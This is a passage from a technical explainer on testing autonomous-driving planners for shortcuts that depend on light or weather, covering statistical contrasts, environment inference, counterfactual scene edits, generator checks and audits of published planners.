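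These are mostly problems with training a network to be stable. Testing a finished planner is easier, because the tester does not have to search through all possible networks and can make the environments overlap by putting the same billboard into each. But the tester may still have too few kinds of environment, and opposite errors can still cancel in an average.

### Testing a finished planner

A trained planner whose response to a billboard changes with the light would look stable if the tester counted the light as part of the cue. To detect the change, the tester has to compare the effect of the billboard alone across environments.

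The first step is to measure the cue's influence, meaning how much the planned path changes when the cue is removed and everything else is kept. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, the physics-grounded audit of driving planners mentioned earlier, compute it for object i as

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, s) − f(Q without i, s)‖.

Q is the planner's internal list of objects, s is the state of the car, f is the planned path, and the bars denote the distance between the two paths. The method then measures how much the influence varies across groups of scenes that differ in weather, road or time.

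An analysis of variance can test whether such variation is larger than chance would explain. It compares the spread of the average influence between environments with the spread among scenes within each environment. Suppose removing a billboard moves the path by an average of 1.2 metres in sun and 0.2 metres each in rain and at night. If each environment has 40 scenes and a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the ratio of the two spreads, called F, is about 21. If the true averages were equal, F would exceed roughly 3.1 only 5% of the time.

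Distances are never negative, so they do not show whether the planner sped up or slowed down. They also tend to be larger at higher speeds, when the planned path is longer. Guo and colleagues divide each influence by the largest one in the scene, but this makes an object's score depend on what else is present. A billboard that moves the path by half a metre scores 0.5 beside a car that moves it by one metre, but 1 on an empty road.

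An interaction contrast on braking avoids some of these problems. It is the effect of the cue in one environment minus its effect in another, here D(sun) − D(night). Suppose a tester has 160 different scenes, 40 for each combination of billboard and light, and the planner brakes as follows.

| | With billboard | Without billboard | Effect of billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 30 of 40 (75%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0.70 |
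| Night | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 |

The contrast is (0.75 − 0.05) − (0.05 − 0.05) = 0.70. If the scenes are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, where p is the share of scenes with braking and n the number of scenes:

√[(0.1875 + 0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0.0475) / 40] ≈ 0.09.

The contrast is almost eight standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the same braking rates, the uncertainty depends on how many observations are in each cell.

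| Scenes per cell | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.34 to 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 1.20 |

The error doubles each time the cells shrink to a quarter of their size. The formula is also unreliable in small cells. If the true rate of braking is 5%, a cell of 10 scenes has a 60% chance of containing no braking, and the formula then gives a rate of zero with no uncertainty. An exact or permutation test, which does not depend on this approximation, would be safer.

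Scenes from the same drive may not be independent. Forty frames from four drives past the same billboard may hold little more information than four independent scenes, and with four scenes per cell the standard error would be about 0.29. Testing each scene both with and without the billboard usually lowers the standard error. If the planner brakes in the same two scenes with or without it, in sun and again at night, the standard error falls from 0.09 to about 0.07.

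### Testing many cues

A tester who does not know which cue is at fault may test many, such as billboards, mailboxes, shop signs and parked bicycles. If 20 harmless cues each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each cue for differences between sun and rain, sun and night, and rain and night makes 60 tests, which would produce three false alarms on average.

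The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Peters and colleagues use it when they compare several environments. For 20 cues, each test must be significant at the 0.25% level, so the contrast must lie about 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0. The contrast of 0.70 passes easily. If a weaker shortcut makes the planner brake in 25% of the sunny billboard scenes, compared with 5% of the others, the contrast is 0.20. With 40 scenes per cell, that is 2.2 standard errors, which is enough for a single planned test but not for one of 20. The tester would need about 75 scenes per cell for this contrast to pass.

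Correcting for multiple comparisons makes weak shortcuts harder to find. A tester could instead use one set of drives to pick out suspicious cues and a second set to test only those.

### Justified caution and global shortcuts

Suppose a planner brakes for a pedestrian near the lane more readily in rain. In dry weather it brakes in 60% of scenes with the pedestrian and 5% of scenes without, and in rain the rates are 85% and 10%. The pedestrian's effect is therefore 0.55 in dry weather and 0.75 in rain, a contrast of 0.20. With 100 scenes per cell, the standard error is about 0.07, so the test flags the pedestrian, as it would flag a billboard with the same contrast. Because the difference is real, more data would only strengthen the evidence for it. A developer who then forced the two effects to be equal could remove caution that the planner should have.

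The test cannot detect a global shortcut, such as braking for mailboxes in every environment, because every contrast between environments is zero, however many scenes the tester uses.

Guo and colleagues attribute this second problem to the faithfulness assumption. In causal inference, faithfulness usually means that the statistical pattern in the data reflects the causal structure rather than an accidental cancellation. Peters and colleagues give an example where it fails. One variable raises the outcome directly and lowers it by the same amount through a second variable, so its total effect is zero. Setting either variable to zero in a new environment leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, provided that the noise in the two variables has the same distribution. The empty set then passes the test, so the method finds no causes although there are two.

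Similarly, a planner might learn to react more strongly to billboards at night, while darkness hides just enough of them from the camera to cancel the difference. D(e) would then be the same by day and by night, even though both the planner's rule and the billboards' visibility differ. Such exact cancellations should be rare because they require a numerical coincidence.

Guo and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the assumption that any link that stays the same in every observed environment is causal. Global shortcuts break that assumption even without a numerical coincidence. For example, people put mailboxes on residential streets, where traffic is slow, so the link between mailboxes and slow driving can stay the same in all weathers.

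If queues and billboards always appear together in the recordings, the queue alone passes the test of invariant causal prediction, and so does the billboard alone. The method keeps only variables shared by every set that passes, so it returns nothing. A tester who treats a stable influence as legitimate, however, would wrongly accept the billboard. Guo and colleagues therefore combine the variation across environments with a physics prior, a score of whether the object could affect the car's path at all. They report that, without this prior, an invariance criterion made planners more stable only by also suppressing objects that mattered.

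### Missing and coarse labels

All these tests need an environment label for each scene. A coarse label such as "sunny", which covers both low sun ahead and high sun behind, can dilute a shortcut's effect until it is barely distinguishable from chance. Suppose a test uses 40 sunny scenes with a billboard and 40 without, and the sun is low and ahead in 10 of each. If the planner brakes in 75% of the scenes that combine low sun ahead with a billboard, and in 5% of all others, its braking rate across all sunny scenes is 22.5% with a billboard and 5% without.

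When all sunny scenes share the label "sunny", the planner brakes in 9 of the 40 with a billboard, or 22.5%. The contrast with night is 0.175, about 2.0 standard errors from zero. If the tester gives the scenes with low sun ahead their own label, their contrast with night is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.16, which puts it 4.3 standard errors from zero. The finer label gives much stronger evidence although it uses only a quarter of the sunny scenes.

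Finer labels do not always help, because the groups eventually become too small and the number of tests grows. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifying more causes and having enough data. Merging environments keeps their guarantee valid, but the method may then identify fewer causes. They also allow an analyst to split a single data set into environments, as long as the splitting variable is not the outcome or something the outcome affects. A tester could split drives by the angle between the sun and the direction of travel, which can be calculated from the time, place and heading. If the outcome is braking, the tester could not split drives by whether the car stopped, because braking causes stopping.

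### Finding environments in the data

If there are no useful environment labels, an algorithm can try to infer them. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager and colleagues (2020) take a trained reference model and search for the division of the data across which it is least stable. They then train a new model to be stable across the resulting groups.

For example, suppose the recordings contain 100 sunny billboard scenes, 80 with a queue and braking and 20 with neither. A reference model that brakes for billboards in sunshine is right in 80 and wrong in 20. If these are split into two groups, the billboard predicts braking in the first and no braking in the second, so a new model cannot be right in both by relying on the billboard. The method cannot help if the recordings contain no sunny billboards on empty roads, because the second group consists of those scenes.

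This can work well when the reference model has learned the shortcut. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that on Colored MNIST the inferred environments could improve on the hand-made ones, and that they allow stable training to start from a single environment. But in that data set colour is easier to learn than shape and more predictive, so the reference model almost certainly uses it. A planner that had already learned to brake for queues would make errors for other reasons, and we might learn nothing about billboards by dividing the scenes by those errors.

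*ZIN* (Lin et al., 2022) objects to this dependence on the reference model and to the lack of a theoretical guarantee. More generally, it shows that no method can learn the stable relation from mixed data without environment labels, extra information or further assumptions.

Mixing scenes from different environments can hide which feature is equally reliable in all of them. Suppose two features, A and B, each match the driver's braking in 80% of scenes. Both match in 64%, only A in 16%, only B in 16% and neither in 4%. If half the scenes come from day and half from night, and the features match independently within each half, at least two cases could produce these percentages. In the first, A matches in 80% of scenes both by day and at night, while B matches in 90% by day and 70% at night. In the second, the figures for A and B are swapped. An algorithm that receives only the mixed scenes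 must name the same feature as the reliable one in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Labelling each scene as day or night is enough to tell the cases apart.

Lin and colleagues therefore give the algorithm extra information about each scene. It learns to use this information to group scenes into environments, choosing the grouping under which the current model looks least stable, and trains the model to do well in every environment. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for this method to find the stable relation in a fairly general setting. Driving recordings are well suited to it because they often include the time and the car's location and heading.

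Another response is to add assumptions about how the environment, the features and the outcome are related. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) does this with two networks that train in alternation. One infers environments, and the other learns a stable predictor that helps the first improve the environments it infers. This approach needs no hand-made labels, but if its assumptions are wrong for driving data, the inferred environments may be wrong too.

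A tester could adapt environment inference to a finished planner by searching for the groups of scenes between which a cue's effect differs most, but an unrestricted search will nearly always find a difference. Suppose the planner brakes for a billboard in 8 of 40 scenes, for reasons unrelated to the light, and never brakes without the billboard. Separating those 8 scenes from the other 32 gives effects of 1 and 0, as though the environment fully determined whether the billboard causes braking. The search should therefore group scenes only by variables that braking cannot affect, such as sun angle, rainfall and road type, and the tester should repeat the comparison on drives that the search did not use.

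## Tests that change the light or weather and keep the scene

Recorded drives in sunshine and at night often come from different roads with different traffic, so a tester can learn more by making versions of one scene that differ only in the light and the cue. Testing the billboard takes four versions: sunshine and night, each with and without the billboard.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a billboard on a straight, empty road. The table gives invented values for the speed its planner plans for the car to reach after three seconds.

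| | With billboard | Without billboard |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 8 m/s | 13 m/s |
| Night | 12 m/s | 12 m/s |

The billboard lowers the planned speed by 5 m/s in sunshine and does not change it at night. The interaction contrast for this single scene is therefore −5 m/s, whereas the statistical tests computed the contrast from braking rates in many scenes. Without the billboard, the planner drives 1 m/s slower at night than in sunshine. This slowdown affects both night versions equally, so it cancels out, as does everything else the four versions share, such as the width of the road. Averaging the contrast over many scenes then shows how general the reaction is.

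With yes-or-no braking, leaving out any one of the four versions makes it impossible to tell certain planners apart.

| Version left out | Result in the other three | Two planners that would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun with billboard | Never brakes | One that brakes for billboards only in sun; one with no fault |
| Sun without billboard | Brakes only for the sunny billboard | One that brakes for billboards only in sun; one that brakes in any bright scene |
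| Night with billboard | Brakes only for the sunny billboard | One that brakes for billboards only in sun; one that brakes for billboards at any hour |
| Night without billboard | Brakes for the billboard in both kinds of light, but not in the sunny scene without it | One that brakes for billboards at any hour; one that brakes for sunny billboards and for darkness |

Many tests compare only two versions of a scene. If the tester keeps the billboard and changes the light, a change in the planner's output shows that the planner is sensitive to light, but the cause could be the billboard, the brightness or a poor night image. If the tester removes the billboard only in sunshine, a change shows that the planner relies on the billboard there, but not whether it also does so in other light.

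The scene must also allow the planner's behavior to differ between versions. With a red traffic light ahead, a planner should stop in all four versions, so the contrast would be zero whatever it had learned about billboards. In a simulator where the planner controls the car, braking in one version puts the car in a different place, and the versions no longer show the same scene. The cleanest comparison uses the first planned path, computed from the same position and speed in each version.

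If the billboard had almost no effect at night, a fifth version with the billboard floodlit would test whether that was only because the camera had not captured it.

### Driving success when the conditions change

Studies of robustness usually change the conditions and measure how well the system drives. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, did this in VISTA, a simulator that re-projects recordings of real roads so that a network can steer through them. They described each environment by five factors:

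- scene (rural or urban)
- season
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
- time (day or night)
- other road users (cars or animals)

They then tested driving policies, networks that turn camera images directly into steering and throttle, in environments that differed from the training environment in one, two or three factors. Each test episode lasted up to 200 simulator steps, a little under seven seconds, and counted as a success if no event ended it early.

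The main comparison used policies trained on dry summer days on rural roads with cars. Three of them used image features from DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, large networks already trained on broad collections of images. Mallak and Maalouf left those networks unchanged and trained only a small transformer on top.

| Policy | Average success in changed environments |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 36.9% |
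| Convolutional network | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 49.2% |
| Vision transformer, one frame | 57.2% |
| Transformer on DINO features | 84.0% |
| Transformer on CLIP features | 86.4% |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 88.5% |

The best policy took more than two seconds to process each image, compared with about 17 milliseconds for the plain transformer, so it would be hard to use in a moving car.

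Averaged across policies, changing day to night lowered success by 31.00% relative to the training environment, almost the same as changing rural roads to urban ones (31.15%). Swapping cars for animals lowered it by 10.27%, and moderate rain by only 6.86%. The effects were not additive: urban roads at night lowered success by 28.63%, less than either change alone, although the two separate drops sum to about 62%. Changing both spring to summer and day to night lowered success by 81.02%.

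Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges at night, which would explain the small drop on urban roads. Their figures for the BLIP-2 policy, which was trained only on rural summer days, are also consistent with a more ordinary explanation. The policy had the following success on urban roads in summer.

| Urban condition | With cars | With animals |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60.6% | 63.6% |
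| Rainy day | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| Dry night | 84.8% | 86.0% |

Rain seems to help almost as much as darkness, even though it doesn't bring street lighting. The dry daytime recordings may have contained harder roads. The tests excluded the training scenes and appear to have matched the rest by category, without relighting the same stretch of road, so an effect of the road could be mistaken for an effect of the light. The 81% drop must come from policies trained in spring, while the main comparison used policies trained in summer, so some of the difference may come from the training data.

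As in the CARLA weather studies, a drop in success would not show which cue caused it, even in a well-matched comparison. Missing image information is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 92.1% of episodes on rural roads at night. Policies may have failed because night images looked unfamiliar or because they had learned to follow something visible only by day, such as the shadow along a kerb, and the success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

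The billboard fault might not show up. A car that brakes for no reason on an empty road stays in its lane and hits nothing, so it can still complete its 200 steps.

### Benchmarks of glare and damaged images

Some benchmarks keep the scene fixed but change the quality of the image. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) starts with ten short clips filmed through the windscreen in Michigan and makes 60 damaged copies of each, using 12 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. These include fog, rain, glare, low light, motion blur and a partly covered lens. Every damaged copy matches its clean original pixel by pixel in position, so the traffic and the road are the same in both.

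Each clip comes with a sensor-health score between 0 and 1, calculated from the kind and severity of the damage. A baseline network's predictions of this score from the images correlated only weakly with the actual scores (0.34 over all 610 clips). The correlation was high for underexposure (0.77) but slightly negative for sensor noise (−0.16). These results measure how well a network recognises damaged images. They don't show how a planner would drive, and nobody removed a cue from the clips, so they supply at most one column of the two-by-two design.

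Damaging an image also differs from changing the time of day, because a darkened daytime clip keeps its daytime shadows, traffic and unlit headlamps. Such a clip can therefore separate the loss of image information from the other changes that come with night. If a planner brakes for a billboard in sunshine but not at night, a tester could darken the sunny clip in steps. If the planner keeps braking until the billboard is barely visible, but ignores an equally visible billboard in a real night scene, lost image information is a poor explanation for the difference.

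Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, collected 2,157 images of traffic signs in strong sun glare from dashcam videos filmed around Orlando, Florida. They trained seven kinds of detector on three sets of images and tested them on signs in glare. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector both finds and labels the signs.

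| Training images | Average score on signs in glare |
|---|---|
| LISA, an American sign dataset without strong glare | 19.4 |
| GLARE | 39.6 |
| Both | about 45 |

The last figure is the average of the seven detectors' individual scores; the text of the paper gives 42.3. Training on glare roughly doubled the score, so the images still contained some of the information that the first group of detectors missed. But some of the gain may have nothing to do with glare, because the GLARE training and test images came from the same area and the same set of cameras, and for some rare signs from the same video. There was also no test on the same signs without glare.

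Both datasets measure sensor degradation and how well a network copes with it, not whether the network has learned a shortcut.

### Altering an image to find the cue

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, changed individual features of images to find out which ones the network MonoDepth uses to estimate distances from a single camera image. As a car gets farther away, it looks smaller and its wheels meet the road higher up in the image. These two changes always occur together in ordinary recordings, so the network could rely on either one.

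To separate the effects of size and position, the researchers cut cars out of some street images and pasted them into others. In one set, both size and position changed with distance, as they would in reality. In another, only the position changed, and in a third, only the size. The network estimated distance well when both changed and fairly well when only the position changed. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same, because it had learned to rely on where an object touches the ground.

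This explained why the network's depth map showed flat road where a fridge and a dog had been pasted onto the road. When Van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow under each object, like the shadows under cars in the training images, the network detected the dog and the lower part of the fridge. Removing parts of a car gave a consistent result. The network still filled in almost the whole car when only its bottom and side edges were left.

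The shadow under an object depends on the light. It might be sharp and dark in sunshine but hard to distinguish from the road at night, so a system that has learned to rely on it could detect an unfamiliar obstacle in some conditions and miss it in others. The experiment shows that the shadow matters, but not that its effect changes with the weather. The shadow result comes from only a few examples, and all the test images came from one set of daytime recordings.

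The conference version of the paper extended the tests to four published networks, all of which used the position of familiar objects, not their size, to estimate depth. Van Dijk and de Croon add that detecting unfamiliar objects may depend on features that are not always present. A later blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, reproduces the MonoDepth results and repeats the tests on a transformer.

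Changing only the light is hard because removing the sun also removes shadows, which this network uses as part of its evidence that an object is there. Whether a tester should count this as an effect of light or of a separate cue depends on the purpose of the test. The tester could measure the shadow's effect separately by keeping the image bright and removing only the shadow.

### Editing a scene until the decision changes

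Van Dijk and de Croon had to guess which features might matter before they could test them. A counterfactual explanation method instead starts with the network's decision and searches for a small, recognisable change to the image that reverses that decision.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, built such a search for driving scenes. Their method first divides the image into regions such as road, cars, buildings and traffic lights. It then describes the appearance of each kind of region with a list of numbers, z, from which a generator can redraw the image. The search looks for the z that minimises

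L_decision(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z₀).

S is the layout of the regions, G the generator, M the network under test, y the opposite decision and z₀ the description of the original image. The first term is small when the network gives the opposite decision, and the second is small when the new image stays close to the original. λ sets the balance between them. Because S is fixed, the search can change how things look but can't move them.

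Without a generator, the search could alter individual pixels, and it would usually find a pattern that reverses the decision but that people can't notice. Such adversarial changes reveal a weakness in the network, but nobody could describe it as a reaction to something recognizable, such as a billboard.

Jacob and colleagues tested a network that decides from a single image whether a car can move forward, by searching for edits to the image that would reverse the decision. Some of the edits were reassuring, since turning a traffic light green or switching off another car's brake lights changed the decision to "move forward". But when the search could change only the traffic lights, a green light was enough to reverse the decision even with a stopped car blocking the way. When it could change only the buildings, it added a green gleam to the facades to produce "move forward" and a red gleam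 to produce "stop".

A decision that changes with these gleams is close to a lighting-dependent fault, since a low red sun can also colour a facade. But the search could use whichever gleam worked best, so it shows that some gleam can reverse the decision. It doesn't show whether gleams from a real sunset or a shop sign would do so.

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also lets the layout change. Its generator draws a scene from 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape and appearance, which often correspond to single objects. The search can move, restyle, add or remove blobs, and a user can limit it to one object. In one scene where the network had not chosen "stop", moving the car in front closer and making its brake lights clearer changed the decision. Adding brake lights to another vehicle also changed it, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

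They also tested whether people could use these edits to find a fault. They trained a network to decide whether a car can turn right and deliberately made cars on the left side of the road affect its decision too. Forty people looked at images with the network's decisions, and half of them also saw the edited versions. Those who saw the edits then predicted the network's decisions on new images correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked what they had understood, 65% of those who saw the edits mentioned the left side, and none of the others did.

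That is a clear benefit, but the scoring was crude because it counted any answer containing the word "left". A third of the people who saw the edits still missed the flaw. The flaw was also a global shortcut, and one that appears only in sunshine would presumably be harder to spot among edits made in mixed weather.

Later work in this line includes *SAFE* (2023) and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025). *SAFE* discusses counterfactual explanations for automated driving that account for saliency, which is how much each part of an image affects the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a simpler approach of removing objects from a scene to find which ones change the decision from "stop" to "go" when removed.

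For the billboard question, a search is best suited to finding possible shortcuts to test. A tester could run it separately on sunny and night scenes. If it often changed "go" to "stop" by adding billboards to sunny scenes but never to night ones, the effect of billboards would be worth checking with a two-by-two test. The search can't replace that test because it makes a different edit in every scene and stops when the decision changes, so the sunny and night edits may not be comparable. In the two-by-two test, the tester chooses one edit beforehand and makes it in every scene. The networks in these two studies made yes-or-no decisions from single images, and a planner that outputs a path could respond more gradually.

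### Relighting and generated scenes

Turning a sunny photograph into a night one is harder than removing a billboard from it. The two broad approaches are relighting and generation.

Relighting software reconstructs the shapes and surfaces in a scene from recordings of a real road, estimates the direction and strength of the light, and then draws the same scene under a different light. Because the shapes are explicit, the road and the cars stay where they were. The main weakness is in separating surfaces from light. If the software treats a shadow on the asphalt as dark paint, the shadow stays on the road when the scene is redrawn at night. The software also has to add light sources that were off during the day, such as headlamps, street lamps and lit windows.

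A generative world model is a network trained on driving video to produce what the camera would record next, based on the previous frames and the car's actions. If its training data included descriptions of the light and weather, a tester can request the same road at night or in rain. The model can draw wet reflections and headlamp beams without anyone programming them, and it can respond when the planner steers differently. But it may have no explicit record of the scene, which the test needs to keep the same.

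The generator learns from recordings that contain their own coincidences. If night roads in those recordings were mostly empty, a request for "night" may produce fewer cars as well as less light, which would bring back the confounder the test was meant to remove. Ding and colleagues deliberately built the same link between night and emptier roads into their training environment.

The four-way comparison gives some protection against side effects of the generator. If the tester makes the night scene first and then removes the billboard from it, both night versions have the same side effects, such as missing cars or an oddly smooth road surface. These would change the planned speed equally in both versions, so they would not alter the measured effect of the billboard at night.

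The protection fails when the side effect changes how the planner responds to the billboard. Suppose a planner brakes for billboards only if another car is in view, whatever the light. The sunny scene contains a distant car, but the generator leaves it out of the night scene. The planner would then slow down for the billboard in the sunny scene and ignore it at night, producing much the same speeds as a planner that brakes for billboards only in sunlight. The tester would measure the billboard's effect correctly in each version but wrongly attribute the difference to the light.

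### Checking the generator

The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance, would not detect such changes to the scene. It compares the overall statistics of a collection of generated images with those of a collection of real ones, and lower scores are better. On driving scenes, STEEX (Jacob and colleagues) scored 58.8 and an earlier method 141.6, and OCTET (Zemni and colleagues) improved on STEEX. A low distance means that the images look like driving scenes as a group, but a generator could achieve one while moving a car from one lane to another in every scene.

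A more relevant check compares the versions of each scene. The tester could run an independent object detector on all four and confirm that the same cars, pedestrians and signs are in the same places. If the scene is based on a recording with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, the tester can also compare the versions with the recorded distances, which the generator did not produce. Detectors do worse in the dark, so if the detector doesn't find a car in the night version, a person needs to look at the image before concluding that the generator made an error.

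OCTET also redraws each scene without any intended change before editing it, as a control. The network under test should give the same decision for the redrawn image as for the original. If it does not, the redrawing has altered something that affects the decision. This control is necessary because, as STEEX shows, small redrawing errors can change regions outside the one the user selected.

The check in OCTET is somewhat lenient, however, because the redrawing step adjusts the image to keep the internal features of the network under test close to their original values. The adjustment is therefore partly responsible for the agreement, and a second network might respond differently to the same image. For a planner test, it would be safer to redraw the scene without using the planner and then compare its paths on the original and the copy.

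To test the effect of light, a tester should compare a generated night scene with a redrawn sunny scene rather than the original photograph, so that both contain traces of the generator. The tester could also turn the night scene back into a sunny one. If the planner then no longer brakes for the billboard, something other than the light has changed. If it still brakes, that is weaker evidence that only the light changed, since the generator might remove a car at night and restore it by day.

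A further check is to start from real night recordings and generate sunny versions, because the generator's mistakes should then appear in the sunny images instead of the night ones. Both directions could still share an error if the generator tends to remove objects from night roads and add them to sunny ones, so the object lists remain necessary.

Edits to the cue need controls too. Removing a billboard leaves a patch that the editing software has to fill in, and the planner might react to the patch. The tester can measure that reaction with a sham edit, which replaces a piece of plain wall of the same size at the same distance. The sham edit should be made in both kinds of light, since a badly filled patch may stand out in sunshine but be invisible at night. Deleting the billboard from the planner's internal list of objects, if the list includes it, avoids this problem but does not test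 the camera image or object detection.

Testers should edit shadows and reflections together with the object that causes them, unless they want to study them separately. Van Dijk and de Croon's fridge example suggests how much can depend on this. If the software relights a parked car but leaves out the dark edge beneath it, a network that relies on that edge may miss the car, and the tester could mistake the software's error for the network's failure at night.

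The most direct way to check the procedure is to run it on planners whose faults are known. Zemni and colleagues did this for a global fault when they trained their flawed right-turn network. For a fault tied to the light, a tester could train one planner to brake for billboards only in sunshine, a second to brake for them at any hour and a third to ignore them. The test should show that billboards affect the first planner only in sunshine, the second equally in sun and at night, and the third not at all. If the third also appears to brake for billboards in generated sunshine, the generator or the edit is at fault, and the tester can't trust the results for other planners until the cause is found.

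## Audits of trained planners on recorded drives

Nobody knows in advance which reactions of a planner trained on real drives are faults. Audits of such planners have found reactions to objects that should not matter and heavy reliance on the car's own speed. But the main audits do not compare the effect of the same cue in different light or weather, so they could not have shown that a shortcut is specific to certain conditions.

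These audits need a substitute for the right answer, and researchers have mostly used either the object's position and speed or the judgement of human labellers.

### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues used position and speed in their audit of SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner that builds a list of objects from six camera images. They ran the audit on the 81 validation frames of nuScenes-mini, a small sample of the nuScenes recordings. The part of the network that plans the path uses the 50 objects that the detector is most confident about. They deleted these objects one at a time, 4,016 in all, and recalculated the path after each deletion.

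An object counted as relevant if its physics prior was at least 0.6, which usually meant that it was ahead of the car and in its way. It counted as irrelevant if the prior was below 0.2, for example if it was well off to the side or behind. On average, deleting a relevant object changed the path about 9.5 times as much as deleting an irrelevant one. But in some frames, deleting the most influential irrelevant object changed the path about as much as deleting an average relevant one.

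That second finding looks more alarming than it is because it compares a maximum with an average. The audit had only 64 relevant objects in total but about 39 irrelevant ones per frame, and the largest of 39 values will usually be far above their mean. If the influences followed an exponential distribution, the largest of 39 would average about 4.3 times the mean, well short of 9.5. Taking the maximum therefore probably doesn't explain the whole finding, although a distribution with a longer tail could give a ratio close to 9.5.

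Guo and colleagues also flagged objects that had a large influence despite a low physics prior. The 150 flagged objects had a mean influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the relevant objects. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a direct sign of causal confusion, but they chose the flagged objects partly for their large influence, so the average was bound to be high.

Some of the flagged reactions may be sensible. A car approaching quickly from behind can be a good reason not to change lanes, and a row of parked cars shows where the road goes. The prior also relies on the planner's own detector, so an error in an object's position or speed can put the object in the wrong group.

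### Two scenes in daylight

In the official nuScenes split, the 81 frames come from two scenes of about 20 seconds each, one in Boston and one in Singapore, both filmed by day. The audit might therefore have flagged a reaction that SparseDrive has only in daylight, but these frames would not have been enough to distinguish it from a global shortcut. Adding one night scene would not have solved the problem, because the road and the traffic would have changed along with the light.

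The part of the audit score that reflects variation between environments had no effect here, because it requires repeated measurements of the same object and Guo and colleagues audited each frame separately. They also cleared the planner's memory between frames, so their results describe SparseDrive without the history it would have on the road.

The audit would have missed a billboard shortcut in any weather because it deleted only objects on the detector's list, which includes vehicles and pedestrians but not billboards. If SparseDrive reacts to billboards, it must do so through other image features, which the deletions left in place.

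The audit provides some evidence that SparseDrive responds mostly to objects that could affect its path. But it covers only 40 seconds of driving, and many of the 4,016 deletions involve the same few parked cars and pedestrians, seen again half a second later, so there are far fewer than 4,016 independent observations.

### Why distance from the human path misses these faults

Developers usually score a planner on recorded drives by its L2 error, the distance between the planned position and the position the human driver reached. On nuScenes, they average this distance over the next few seconds. When Guo and colleagues hid the flagged objects from SparseDrive, its average L2 error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They describe the error as unchanged and conclude that L2 error cannot be used to tell whether a planner responds to the right objects.

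The change is small, but it is an increase of about 8%. Another explanation is that some of the hidden objects were useful. The paper's own measure of stability improved only from 0.887 to 0.896. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the paper used the physics prior to choose both the objects to hide and the objects for the stability test.

A comparison of planners with and without cameras provides stronger evidence against the L2 error. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known end-to-end planners.

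| Planner | Information available | Average L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | Own motion and command | 0.35 m |
| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m |
| Fixed rule: go straight at the current speed | Own motion | 0.83 m |
| UniAD | Cameras, no own motion | 1.03 m |
| VAD | Cameras, no own motion | 1.25 m |

The small network does well because 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. It could no more brake for a pedestrian than for a billboard, but this inability hardly affects its L2 error.

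Li and colleagues then altered the inputs of a trained VAD planner. The detection score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the planner found and described the objects around it.

| Change to the input | Average L2 error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| Glare added to the images | 0.44 m | 41.7 |
| Snow added | 0.45 m | 36.1 |
| Fog added | 0.45 m | 34.3 |
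| Rain added | 0.45 m | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.0 |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |

Blank images raised the L2 error by only 0.02 metres compared with glare. A stable L2 error in rain is therefore not evidence that a planner copes with rain. The planner may be making little use of its cameras in any weather. Other measures were somewhat more sensitive. With blank images, the share of planned paths that hit another object rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%.

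The large effect of the reported speed is harder to interpret, because any planner should depend on the car's speed, which limits where the car can be a second later. The planner's output barely changes when the images are blank, and this is better evidence of a fault. Continuing the current motion regardless of the images is a global shortcut, because it fits most of the recordings in any weather.

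The billboard fault could disappear in such a score. Suppose a validation set has 6,000 frames, of which 30 show a sunny billboard beside an open road. If the planner brakes in all 30 and ends up 4 metres short on average, the overall L2 error rises by only 0.02 metres. In sunny billboard frames with a queue, the human driver braked too, so the faulty rule may even improve the score. Testing on recordings also returns the car to the human driver's position in every frame, so an unnecessary stop cannot hold up the traffic behind or cause a collision later in the drive.

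Improving a planner can make its L2 error worse. When Li and colleagues trained their own simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout, the share of its paths that crossed the edge of the road fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres.

### Removing road users that did not affect the driver

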